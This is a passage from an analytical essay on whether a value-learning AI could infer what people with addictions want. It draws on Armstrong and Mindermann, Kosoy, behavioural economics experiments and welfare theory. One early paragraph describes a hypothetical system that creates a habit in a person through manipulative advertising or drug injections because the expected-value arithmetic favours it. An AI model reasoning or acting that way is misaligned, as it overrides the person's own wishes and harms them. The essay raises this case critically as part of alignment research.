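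Looking inside the decision process is more promising. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob, which could serve either of two opposite goals. She might want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read which calculation she performed, as long as the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

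The evening-before test is still useful, but the theorem shows that it relies on an assumption. Suppose the smoker's pleasure is 6 and the later harm only 5, so that smoking really is worth it, but the smoker is overcautious when planning ahead and counts the later harm at 1.6 times its true size. Smoking tonight is worth 6 − 5 = +1, while smoking tomorrow seems worth 6 − 8 = −2. This smoker makes the same choices as the present-biased one, both on the night and the evening before, but their mistake is the plan to abstain. The test can show that the two judgements conflict, but the learner needs a further assumption to identify which one is the error.

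Similar doubts arise when a system creates the habit itself. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can change what a person does, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to drug injections. The new behaviour is consistent both with the person now wanting what they are doing and with the system having overridden what they want. Even a system that assigns a much higher probability to the second explanation may create the habit. Suppose a person left alone would reach a value of 5, and a new habit would be worth 10 if they came to want it and 4.9 if they did not. If the system gives the first possibility a 5% chance, the habit has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4.9 = 5.155, which is more than 5, so the system creates it.

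Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone cannot give a learner the "normative assumptions" it needs, meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they routinely judge one another's preferences and failings and often agree. Someone who sees a smoker throw away a full packet at night and buy another in the morning may well conclude that the smoker wants to quit. But the behaviour fits equally well with a smoker who wants to smoke and repeatedly gives in to an urge to throw cigarettes away.

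## What does a learner that looks for competent pursuit of a goal conclude about addiction?

A learner could infer a person's values by looking for the goal that their behaviour serves unusually well, without starting from a theory of how people make mistakes. Someone watching a stranger play good chess can tell in much the same way that the stranger wants to win. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes this approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), partly in reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Kosoy accepts that any behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way, but argues that a learner can reject such goals because they are too complicated.

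### Scoring behaviour against a goal

Kosoy's measure of intelligence compares what an agent does with what a randomly chosen agent would do. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, Kosoy and Appel define it as follows (leaving out the notation for the agent's own source code):

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[L(π, ζ) ≤ L(G*, ζ)], with π drawn at random from ξ

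- G is the agent, and G* is its policy, meaning its complete rule for what to do in every situation.
- L is a loss function, which gives lower numbers to outcomes that serve the goal better.
- ζ is a set of prior beliefs about how the world works, used to work out the expected loss.
- ξ is the baseline, a random mixture of policies that the agent could have followed.

The probability is therefore the chance that a random policy would serve the goal at least as well as the agent. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. The agent scores 10 bits for a goal if one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well, and 0 if every policy would.

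To infer what someone wants, the learner scores their behaviour against many possible goals. It then subtracts K(U) from each score, where U is the goal written as a utility function and K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. In a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, Kosoy expressed this as a probability:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy serves U at least as well]

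Every extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability, and every extra bit of competence doubles it.

### Ninety cigarettes against a coin

Kosoy does not apply the measure to addiction, so these calculations are only an illustration. Suppose the baseline is a person who tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to smoke. The chance that this person would smoke on at least 90 of 100 evenings, as the smoker in the earlier example did, is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the smoker scores 56 bits for the goal "smoke". The smoker abstained on ten evenings, and almost anyone tossing a coin would abstain on at least that many, so the score for the goal "abstain" is about 0.

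The two goals take about the same amount of code to describe, so K(U) hardly affects the comparison. The learner concludes that the smoker wants to smoke. It is about as confident as the noise-based learner, whose odds of 10¹⁶ to 1 are equivalent to 53 bits. Both learners compare the smoker's choices with random ones, so neither can tell a steady bias from skill.

The error could do more damage here, because Kosoy wants a system that pursues a person's goals significantly better than the person does. For the goal "smoke", that means the person has a cigarette on all 100 evenings.

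### Adding clinic visits and discarded packets

The result may change if the record includes more than evenings. Suppose the learner also sees 40 choices the smoker made in calmer moments, such as whether to keep a clinic appointment, throw away a packet or decline tomorrow's cigarette. In 36 of them, the smoker chose what would help them quit. The table gives the scores against coin tosses, in bits and before subtracting K(U).

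| Choices counted | "Smoke" | "Quit" | "Smoke in the evening, quit the rest of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 evenings | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| All 140 choices | 15 | 0 | 77 |
| 40 calmer choices | 0 | 23 | 23 |

Counting all the choices equally makes the case for "smoke" much weaker than before, but "quit" still scores nothing because most of the choices were to smoke in the evening. The best explanation is now the mixed goal, unless describing it takes over 62 bits more than describing "smoke". The mixed goal describes the smoker's conflict accurately, but a system that served it well would treat that conflict as what the smoker wants. It would book the smoker into a clinic every morning and hand them a cigarette every night.

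A learner would conclude that the smoker wants to quit only if it ignored what the smoker does in the evenings. It would need a reason to trust the calmer choices more, and a measure of how competently someone pursues a goal doesn't provide one.

### Why a coin is the wrong baseline

Coin tosses make the arithmetic easy, but they don't rule out contrived goals. One such goal is to smoke on exactly the 90 evenings when the smoker did. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tosses would achieve this, so the goal scores 100 bits. Listing the ten smoke-free evenings takes about 44 bits of code, and subtracting these leaves 56 bits, roughly the same as for the goal "smoke".

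Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies instead. Kosoy's later proposal builds this preference into the formula for how goal-directed a policy π is:

g₀(π) = max over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)]

Here π′ ranges over all policies that serve U at least as well as π does, given the prior beliefs. The learner looks for a goal that is easy to describe but hard to achieve with a simple policy. The contrived goal now scores about zero, because describing it takes about as much code as describing the behaviour.

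But the goal "smoke" also scores about zero. The policy "smoke every evening" takes very little code and serves that goal better than the smoker did, so under Kosoy's formula the 100 evenings are not evidence that the smoker is competently pursuing anything. This conclusion is more cautious than the one based on the 56 bits, and probably better. Kosoy remarks that there is no standard way to assign a utility function to a rock, and a daily habit, taken by itself, is nearly as simple as a rock's behavior.

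Real smokers face harder problems, such as finding an open tobacconist at midnight in a strange town, and people addicted to illegal drugs may need much more ingenuity to keep up a supply. The learner would count all this planning and ingenuity as evidence that they want the drug.

The formula does not give the same credit for ingenuity in quitting. The policy "never light a cigarette" takes very little code, and it achieves abstinence better than any combination of attending clinics, throwing away packets and avoiding the tobacconist. Someone who does all these things and still smokes is bad at abstaining, judged by smoke-free evenings. The obstacles to getting the drug are mostly external, but most of the obstacles to giving it up are within the person, so the formula favours the drug.

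### Is the urge part of the person?

The learner could correct this imbalance by treating the urge to smoke as an obstacle the person faces. "Never light a cigarette" would then be unavailable on evenings with a cue, just as "smoke" is unavailable when the shops are closed. The learner would count avoiding cues as a skilled way to pursue abstinence.

Kosoy asks a general form of this question, which is where to draw the boundary around an agent. The agent's outputs could be muscle movements or brain signals, and might include its inner monologue. If the boundary is drawn at the muscles, every cigarette is the smoker's choice, but if it is drawn around deliberation, a cigarette triggered by a cue is something that happens to the smoker, as Bernheim and Rangel's theory suggests.

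Kosoy hopes the measure can help locate agents by finding which computations in the world pursue goals competently. In a person with an addiction, such a search might find two candidates, one that plans how to quit and one that is very good at getting the drug. To choose whom to help, Kosoy's full proposal also identifies the user as the agent in the closest two-way contact with the AI. This step might distinguish that person from a neighbour, but it seems unlikely to separate two parts of the same person.

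The proposal also relies on the user's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise. This would help with addiction, since the learner would know how a smoker would respond to an offer of tomorrow's cigarette even if nobody had made one. Kosoy acknowledges that watching someone's behaviour does not reveal their whole policy. The AI would infer the user's goals only from the time before it began to influence the user, so that it would have no incentive to change them. That would discourage the AI from creating an addiction, but would not correct its reading of an existing one.

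### How much can competence reveal?

Even perfect competence leaves some values undetermined. Kosoy conjectured that if an agent is ideal for two different utility functions, those functions must be nearly equivalent. Readers found counterexamples, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, though a revised version might hold. One kind changes the value of what follows an action the agent never takes. Similarly, if a smoker never tries to quit, the value they would place on a life without cigarettes could vary a good deal without changing their behavior.

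A system meant to improve on what people do faces a further difficulty, because people are far from optimal. Kosoy notes that the learner can presumably infer a utility function almost perfectly only when the agent is already close to optimal, which leaves nothing to improve. With a less competent agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better.

The formula may also give low scores to some very capable agents, because a short program can search through a huge number of plans. Kosoy regards the version based only on program length as a toy model, and expects a realistic version to count computing time too.

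MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adapt a framework from inverse reinforcement learning that is closely related to the noisy-choice formula, so under their measure of competence the smoker's evenings would probably also count as serving the goal of smoking. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* instead proposes assessing competence first and looking for goals afterwards. It counts an agent as intelligent if the agent tends to succeed at things that are useful for almost any goal, such as gathering resources.

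By that standard, a very impatient agent looks unintelligent. So would someone who has lost their savings, job and health to a drug, which would give a learner reason to doubt that the person is competently pursuing a goal by using it. But a person who planned consistently and cared little about the future would look just as unintelligent, so the learner still could not tell present bias from impatience.

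### Does irrationality disappear once people notice it?

Kosoy is unconvinced by the objection that people are too irrational to have utility functions. She argues that people change their behaviour when they learn it is irrational, unless the mistake is too minor to be worth the effort. She therefore attributes irrationality to limited computation or information, to errors that become negligible as an agent learns more, or to noise and other effects outside a person's reasoning.

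Addiction is a difficult case for this argument. Many smokers have known for decades that smoking is bad for them by their own standards, and the stakes are high. Kosoy could reply that the cause lies outside the smoker's reasoning. That reply fits cue-triggered smoking fairly well, but it again requires separating the smoker from the urge.

Kosoy also says the theory may need extending to cover people with hyperbolic discounting, but that a person's successive selves might instead act as a single agent through superrationality, in which agents who reason alike cooperate because each expects the others to choose as they do. For the present-biased smoker, smoking tonight is worth +1 to tonight's self, and each later evening of smoking is worth −2. If tonight's choice also settled the next nine evenings, smoking on all ten would be worth 1 − 9 × 2 = −17, and the smoker would abstain. The selves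 of someone who smokes every night are not cooperating, so the learner cannot treat them as one agent with one goal.

### Competent planners with limited foresight

Limited computation, the first of Kosoy's explanations, has its own literature. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) develops a general framework for describing how someone makes a sequence of decisions. Its example, inverse bounded rational control, infers the limits on a person's rationality from their behaviour. It can represent poor choices of action, biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge of the surroundings, whereas a noise-based learner has only the parameter α.

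One common model of bounded rationality supposes that a person starts from a habit and departs from it only as far as limited deliberation allows:

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = habit odds × exp(α × value of smoking)

This removes the noise-based learner's worst restriction, because a strong habit can outweigh a person's values. If smoking is worth −4, α is 0.5 and the habit odds are 66 to 1, the person smokes on 90% of evenings. But the same record also fits a value of +1, an α of 2.2 and habit odds of 1 to 1. The learner can now represent the right answer, that smoking has negative value for the person, but needs other evidence about the strength of the habit to identify it.

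Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model bounded rationality as a limit on how much a person thinks before acting. Their learner infers this budget together with the person's goals. In tests on routes, language and chess, it predicted people's behavior at least as well as models that treat mistakes as random noise. In chess, the inferred budgets were related to the players' skill.

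In chess, a player who can't plan far ahead may take a pawn without seeing that it loses the queen four moves later. Similarly, someone who looks only ten years ahead smokes because they see the pleasure of 6 but not the harm of 10 that comes in twenty years. A learner that recognised this limit could correctly infer that the person would rather abstain if they also saw the harm.

A person who looks only ten years ahead chooses differently from an addict who foresees the harm and consumes anyway. The first accepts tomorrow's cigarette as readily as tonight's, because waiting a day does not bring the harm within those ten years. A present-biased smoker, who sees the harm all along, smokes tonight but declines tomorrow's cigarette.

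Limited planning may still explain part of addiction. A naive smoker foresees the disease but not their own failure to quit, and a model of limited thinking could include that prediction error. A cue might also reduce how much a person thinks at the moment of choice, so that their planning budget is large in the morning and tiny when someone offers them a cigarette. That would reproduce much of Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, but it would not fit Goldstein's heroin user, who knew what the drug would do. A system that attributed this person's behaviour to poor foresight would warn them about consequences they already knew about.

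## What evidence beyond consumption shows what addicts want?

A system could also ask people whether they want to stop. In 2022, the latest year with official US figures, 67.7% of adults who smoked told a national survey that they wanted to quit, and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. The figures had hardly changed since 2015, for which *Quitting Smoking Among Adults* reported 68.0%, 55.4% and 7.4%.

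### What smokers say

*Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, breaks the 2022 figures down by group. Among smokers aged 25 and over, 64.3% of those without a high-school diploma and 67.8% of those with a graduate degree wanted to quit. But only 4.0% of those without a diploma had succeeded, compared with 16.8% of those with a graduate degree. A learner that inferred people's wishes from whether they quit would conclude that the more educated smokers were much more eager to quit, even though nearly the same share of each group said they wanted to.

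The survey has weaknesses. Fewer than half of the people selected responded, and nobody checked their answers with a test. It also counted a quit as successful only after six months, so someone who had stopped three months earlier counted as having tried but not succeeded.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects that smokers can say they want to quit without giving anything up. They know they are supposed to want to, so Caplan gives more weight to what they do. VanFrank and colleagues themselves warn that people may have given the answers they thought were respectable. The objection also applies to the figure for quit attempts, which is also based on what people said.

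One way to answer Caplan is to see whether people who say they want to quit will also put money on it.

### Betting against a cigarette

For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman worked with a bank in the Philippines whose staff approached 2,000 smokers in the street. The bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account. Customers deposited money for six months, usually with a collector who visited every week, and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

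Someone who smokes according to a consistent plan has no use for this account, yet 83 people (11%) opened one. On average they deposited 550 pesos (about $11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. Those who signed up were more likely to have said beforehand that they wanted to stop at some point in their lives (86%, against 72% of those who declined) or that they wanted to stop now (29% against 16%). Smokers' stated wishes therefore gave some information about who would put money in, but not much, since everything the bank had recorded about them explained only about 10% of the variation in who signed up.

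A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9 to 15% passed. The range reflects different assumptions about the many people the bank failed to test.

Even the lowest estimate seems too large to be due to the contract alone. It amounts to about 27 extra quitters among the 781, but only 21 of the people who signed up passed the test. Either chance inflated the estimate or the offer prompted some people who declined it to quit.

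Two-thirds of the smokers who signed up failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. A learner that observed only their smoking would class them with contented smokers, although they had bet their own money that they would stop. Most of those who failed had stopped making deposits early on, so they lost less than the others had put at risk. People misjudge commitments outside addiction too. In *When Commitment Fails*, 55% of low-income savers who chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it defaulted, possibly because they had set the penalty too low.

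Three customers interviewed three years later had mixed reasons. One man had signed up mainly to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer. He quit, but thought he would have stopped eventually anyway. A woman who worked in a smoky bar, where patrons kept offering her free cigarettes, resisted them for fear of losing her savings, but relapsed after the money was no longer at stake. Her case fits present bias better than Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, in which the deposit should have made no difference once a cue had triggered it.

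### Paying to stay sober

In the Philippines, a smoker who was sure of quitting could expect to lose nothing by signing up. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, ran a harder test in which some people had to give up money even if they stayed sober. The subjects were 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who drank regularly. They visited a study office every evening for three weeks and took a breath test.

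Some of the drivers could choose how the study would pay them for the following week. Under the sobriety incentive, they received 120 rupees for each visit if they arrived sober and 60 if they did not. The alternative was a fixed payment, sober or not. When the fixed payment was also 120 rupees, about half of the drivers chose the incentive. When it was 150 rupees, about a third did. The men in that third gave up 30 rupees, a tenth of their usual daily earnings, on each day they arrived sober and 90 rupees on each day they did not.

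Most people will pay far less to restrict themselves. Schilbach cites an American experiment in which 59% of students accepted a commitment to do certain work when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. The drivers had been drinking for more than a decade on average, and Schilbach suggests that this experience had taught them not to trust their own plans. They had also tried the incentive for three days before choosing.

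The incentive raised the share of men who arrived sober by about 13 percentage points. Their total drinking barely changed, because they mostly put off drinking until after the visit. Many of these men wanted to be sober during the day badly enough to pay for it, but the experiment does not show that they wanted to drink less overall. They may have valued the effects of being sober during the day, since men offered the incentive saved over 50% more money at the study office than the control group.

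People's answers can also depend on when a system asks them. Drivers with more alcohol in their blood when they chose were less likely to choose the sobriety incentive. Schilbach notes that drink may have influenced the decision, but also that the incentive probably worked better for men who could arrive sober.

### Why most smokers prefer a reward

Few people accept a commitment if they must put up their own money. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues assigned employees of the pharmacy chain CVS and their relatives and friends to either the usual help or one of several incentive schemes. Some could earn about $800 for quitting smoking. Others had to deposit $150, which they would get back with another $650 if they quit.

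Far more people accepted the reward schemes than the deposit schemes, so the reward schemes led more people to quit overall. But among the estimated 13.7% who would have accepted whichever kind they were offered, the deposits worked better.

The refusals are surprising if smokers believe they will quit. Someone who cared only about money would expect to gain from the deposit scheme if their chance of success was above 150/800, or about 19%. Most smokers turned it down, so they may have been less hopeful than they tend to say, unable to spare $150, or especially unwilling to risk a loss. A learner could not tell which from the refusal alone.

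### People who commit by mistake

Accepting a commitment is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited a set number of times in four weeks. Nobody could gain money by choosing the conditional payment, but 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% at 12 visits and 32% at 16. Researchers have usually taken such figures as evidence that people know they lack self-control.

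Carrera and colleagues then offered the same people the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if they went to the gym less often than the target. Between 27% and 34% accepted. Roughly half the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, which makes no sense as a strategy for self-control. Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have felt pressure to accept.

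The researchers also told some members how often they had been to the gym and warned them that people overestimate this. The warning reduced demand for commitments, though it should have increased demand if commitments attract people who know their own weakness. The researchers estimate that people who took contracts to exercise more were worse off by about $8 to $19 on average, mainly because many missed the target and lost the $80.

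There is still evidence for self-control problems in how gym members value a bonus for each visit. Carrera and colleagues asked members how often they expected to go and how much they would pay for the bonus. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If they value it at $10, the other $2 must come from something else, presumably that the bonus would get them to the gym more often. On average, members valued each extra visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00. The warning raised this measure, as the theory predicts. Errors matter less here than with contracts because people who value the bonus too highly offset those who value it too little. A mistaken "yes" to a contract can't be offset in this way, since no answer is lower than "no".

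It is unclear how far this undermines the studies of addiction. The gym contracts cost nothing if people met the target, while a third of Schilbach's drivers gave up money whether or not they arrived sober, and the drivers' demand for commitment rose slightly with experience. Surveyors had also checked that the drivers understood the choice. But nobody offered them a bonus for arriving drunk, which would have been the equivalent of the test that exposed the mistakes at the gym. Social pressure may also have influenced people in both countries, particularly in the Philippines, where a collector came to the door every week.

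### Do people know how much they will smoke?

Addicts' forecasts are a different kind of evidence because a learner can check them against what happens. In the Philippine control group, 55.5% of smokers predicted they would quit within six months. When the bank tested people six months later, only 9 to 13% of the control group in the largest wave of the study passed, even though a few days without cigarettes were enough to pass. Among the people who opened accounts, 74% predicted they would quit and 35% passed.

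The smokers' forecasts were often wrong in the same direction, as one would expect of people who are naive about their present bias. Consistent planners should not make the same error so often. But the smokers lost nothing by being wrong, so they may have been stating a hope rather than what they expected to do.

Schilbach's drivers were more realistic than the smokers. They slightly overestimated how often they would arrive sober under the incentive, but their forecasts were fairly accurate on average, especially later in the study. They were predicting one week ahead about something they had just tried, while the smokers were predicting six months ahead.

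Carrera and colleagues combined gym members' forecasts, choices and actual visits to estimate how present-biased the members were and how present-biased they thought they were. The members behaved as if β, the weight on everything later than now, was 0.55, but expected to behave as if it was 0.84, so they were aware of their bias but greatly underestimated it. Carrera and colleagues know of only a handful of studies that measure both numbers, including one of smokers by Chaloupka, Levy and White.

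### Taking a medicine against one's own craving

People also reveal something about what they want when they accept treatment. Of the American smokers in the 2022 survey who had tried to quit, 38.3% had used counselling or medication. Nicotine patches were the most common choice (19.6%), followed by nicotine gum or lozenges (18.4%), and 9.6% had taken varenicline, a pill that reduces craving and makes smoking less satisfying.

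Using a nicotine patch is weak evidence against a consistent plan, because even someone following such a plan might want quitting to be less unpleasant. Taking a medicine that only blocks a drug's effect is stronger evidence, as taking disulfiram is, because a person who intends to keep using the drug has no reason to take it.

Low treatment use is weaker evidence of what smokers want. Only 20.4% of smokers without health insurance used any treatment, and about half of the smokers who had seen a health professional received no advice to quit. VanFrank and colleagues also mention medication shortages and limits on insurance coverage. A learner that read low treatment use as a lack of interest would mistake the health system's failings for smokers' preferences.

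Medicines can also show how much craving contributes to use. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave weekly injections of semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug, or a placebo to 48 people with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment for it. Over nine weeks, the semaglutide group craved alcohol less than the placebo group and drank less on drinking days, but had about as many drinking days.

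The semaglutide trial was small and short, but it suggests that reducing craving reduces drinking. This alone does not show that the earlier drinking was a mistake, because a drinker with a consistent plan would also cut back if the medicine made alcohol less enjoyable. Asking people after some weeks of reduced craving whether they want to continue the injections would be more informative. A weekly injection also works as a commitment, because nobody can undo it on a bad evening. But semaglutide also causes weight loss, which gives people another reason to take it.

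### Could they have resisted?

Caplan argues that addicts' responses to incentives show they are acting on their preferences. If a large enough reward or threat would make a heavy drinker stop, the drinker is able to stop and prefers not to.

There is good evidence that incentives can change what addicts choose. Heroin users offered either heroin or money choose differently depending on the amount of money. A review of 33 studies, cited in *Vaping cessation interventions*, found strong evidence that incentives help people stay off cigarettes in the long run. But incentives do not always work. In 2024, Kendzor and colleagues added them to counselling and medication for 320 poorer smokers and found no difference after 26 weeks.

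Some urges, such as the urge to sleep or urinate, eventually become irresistible, whatever the reward for holding out. The urge to smoke seems different, since smokers regularly get through flights and working days without a cigarette. This evidence fits well with the view that smokers can't control their desire for cigarettes but can control whether they smoke.

By contrast, *Smoking & autonomy* argues that smoking is not an autonomous act, because nicotine bypasses people's ability to reflect on what they want. But it also describes smokers who decide to resist and then waver between pleasure now and health later, which sounds more like present bias than losing the power to choose. *Free Will, Black Swans and Addiction* points out that even people who depend on hard drugs can often still choose other rewards.

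A smoker who is able to refuse a cigarette may still smoke it without considering the choice. The psychologist Stephen Tiffany has argued that much drug use is automatic, set off by familiar situations without any conscious craving. A smoker may light up after dinner each night only because nothing interrupts the habit. Because this person never compared smoking with not smoking, the cigarette is weak evidence of what they prefer.

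Caplan's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the premise alone. A present-biased smoker can refuse a cigarette, and will do so for a reward, yet still smokes more than they planned. Ainslie adds that smoking one more cigarette is almost always a reasonable choice, since it brings a near-certain pleasure and does almost no harm. The harm comes from repeating that choice thousands of times. Smokers could have chosen freely each time and still not want to have smoked as much as they did.

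Addicts' claims that they can't stop deserve the same suspicion as their claims that they want to quit. Both are easy to make, and "I can't stop" is more comfortable to say than "I could stop, but I enjoy it".

### Testing the accounts with a small bonus

A bonus like the one offered to the gym members could help distinguish between the accounts of addiction. Suppose a health service offers the smoker from the earlier example $1 for each smoke-free evening out of the next 100. It asks how many smoke-free evenings the smoker expects, and what fixed sum, paid on the same date as the bonus, would be worth as much to them. It also lets the smoker pay to be subject to a fine for smoking, and pay for a way to remove the cues. Without any of these offers, the smoker would abstain on 10 of the 100 evenings.

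| Account | Smoke-free evenings expected | Value of the bonus | Pays for a fine? | Pays to remove cues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent plan | 10 | About $10 | No | No |
| Present bias, naive | About 99 | About $99 | Hardly anything | No |
| Present bias, sophisticated | 10 | Clearly more than $10 | Yes, if the fine is large enough to work | No |
| Cue, and the smoker knows it | 10 | About $10 | No | Yes |

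The naive smoker's bias shows in their forecast, which is wrong by 89 evenings. The sophisticated smoker forecasts correctly, but their bias shows in valuing the bonus for the restraint it will bring. A smoker who ignores money in the hot mode gets no restraint from the bonus, and a fine would only lose them money. This smoker forecasts and values the bonus just as the consistent planner does, so only their willingness to pay for a home without lighters distinguishes them from the planner.

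All four smokers, even the consistent planner, could sincerely say in a survey that they want to quit, so the survey answer is the least useful of these measures for choosing between the accounts.

Real addicts probably fall into different rows. The Philippine smokers' forecasts suggest that many were naive, while the few who opened accounts knew themselves well enough to want a penalty. The one-third of Schilbach's drivers who paid for sobriety look sophisticated, and the woman in the bar could resist cues while her savings were at stake. A learner that applied one explanation to everyone would misjudge many of them. It could find out which explanation fits a particular person only by making that person such offers.

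## When a person's wishes conflict, which should count?

Suppose a learner has tested the smoker thoroughly and correctly inferred that they are present-biased. It estimates that the smoker values smoking at +1 when the evening comes and at −2 the evening before, and that smoking is worth −4 if pleasure and harm both count in full. Observing more evenings will not settle which of these values the learner should act on, because it already predicts the smoker's behaviour correctly.

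### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people can want some of their own desires to prevail over others. A smoker who craves a cigarette and also wishes to be healthy has two first-order desires. If the smoker wants the wish for health to prevail, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. The idea helps explain the unwilling addict, who, as Rostbøll puts it, wants the drug but does not want to want it. When the craving prevails, this person can say that "a force other than his own" moved him.

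Frankfurt also described a "wanton" addict, who does not care which desire wins, and a willing addict, who is glad to crave the drug. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of the argument, the willing addict would do whatever it took to get the craving back if it lost its force. A learner could try to tell willing addicts from unwilling ones by offering a medicine that removes the craving, which the unwilling addict should accept and the willing addict should refuse. The willing addict may be unable to resist the drug and still not want help, so evidence of compulsion alone does not justify taking the drug away.

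However, a second-order volition is also just a desire. A smoker might want to stop craving cigarettes because friends disapprove, and might also wish to care less about what friends think. It isn't obvious why the second-order volition should take priority. Second-order volitions can also change with the time of day. A present-biased smoker may endorse the craving at nine in the evening and reject it at breakfast.

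### Preferences formed in advance

Many economists who study present bias give priority to what the smoker wants at breakfast. In *Studying Optimal Paternalism* (2003), O'Donoghue and Rabin say that economists deserve to be ignored if they insist that becoming a heroin addict must be best for someone merely because that person chose it. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the extra weight on immediate pleasure as an error. In *Present Bias* (2015), they recommend judging welfare by "long-run utility", which sets β to 1 and so gives −4 for the smoker.

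One argument for this long-run criterion is that the smoker gives tonight extra weight only because it is the present. Yesterday the smoker gave tonight no special importance, and tomorrow the extra weight will shift to tomorrow night.

The criterion still takes a side between the smoker's earlier and later judgements. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives an argument for each. The argument for the earlier judgement is that a choice made in advance is free of the psychological processes that cause lapses of self-control. The argument for the later one is that people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Asking the smoker which judgement should count does not help, because the smoker would have to answer in advance, and so from a distance. One could then ask whether that answer should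 count, and so on without end, much as with Frankfurt's desires about desires.

Economists sometimes avoid taking sides by treating the smoker on each evening as a separate self, and calling a change an improvement only if it leaves no self worse off. Suppose the smoker has ten evenings left and compares smoking on all of them with never smoking. On the first evening, smoking throughout looks worth −17, as before. It looks worth −1 on the ninth and +1 on the tenth. The first nine selves prefer never smoking but the last prefers smoking, so this rule ranks neither option above the other. Never smoking is better by 40 under the long-run criterion.

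O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two approaches often agree, but the last self's objection matters for policy. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla, in *Time Inconsistency and Welfare*, argue that cigarette taxes benefit today's smoker but harm the smoker's future selves, who have less demand for self-control. This challenges Gruber and Köszegi's claim that a small tax helps the smoker as judged on any evening. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla suggest selling people a licence when they start to smoke. Buyers would commit their future selves to a tax with compensation, so that they gain at every age.

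Bernheim and Rangel question whether the last self objects. The calculation assumes that this self doesn't care about the past, but nobody can choose their past, so no choice could confirm the assumption. They therefore look for plans that remain acceptable whatever people feel about their past, and count only decisions that settle the whole plan at once. The best plan is then the one the first self would choose. For the smoker, that means one cigarette tonight (+1) and none on the other nine evenings. The long-run criterion would rule out tonight's cigarette too, so the two standards differ on one evening in ten.

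### Respecting choices unless the person misread the situation

Bernheim and Rangel start with a more cautious rule than the long-run criterion. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They prove that, of all the rules that never overrule a choice, this one settles the most comparisons. But it doesn't settle whether smoking or abstaining is better for a present-biased smoker, who smokes tonight but decides in advance not to smoke tomorrow.

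The rule is especially weak when consequences are far away. If a person decides daily and has a β of 0.95, a benefit a year away counts for almost nothing when the rule is used to judge whether the plan that brings it is better. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may help with brief procrastination but not with saving for retirement. Most of the harm from smoking is at least as distant.

To get clearer answers, Bernheim and Rangel propose ignoring choices in which the person misunderstood the options, perhaps through inattention, forgetting or a wrong forecast. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel argue that drug cues similarly disrupt the brain's forecasts, so a helper should ignore what an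 addict chooses near a cue and respect commitments the addict makes away from cues.

The cue account supports hiding the smoker's lighter, while the consistent-plan account supports leaving the smoker alone. A sophisticated present-biased smoker understands their own bias, so there is no mistaken belief to correct and the conflict remains. A naive one wrongly expects to quit tomorrow, which is at least a reason to distrust a decision to smoke "one last time".

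Goldstein's heroin user is a harder case, because that person knew the drug would be disastrous. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that impairments that stop people from doing what they want may also be grounds for ignoring a choice. But the two theories of cues disagree about whether a cue stops people from doing what they want or changes what they want.

If nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as in severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel would use the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. An addict who meets cues all day might be close to that situation. The helper would then rely mostly on what other people want.

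### When resisting temptation is itself a cost

So far, a smoker who leaves the cigarettes on the table and doesn't smoke has lost nothing. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, disagree. They describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger by noon. This person is better off at a vegetarian restaurant even if they would have resisted the hamburger elsewhere, because resisting is unpleasant. The value of a set of options A is

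U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

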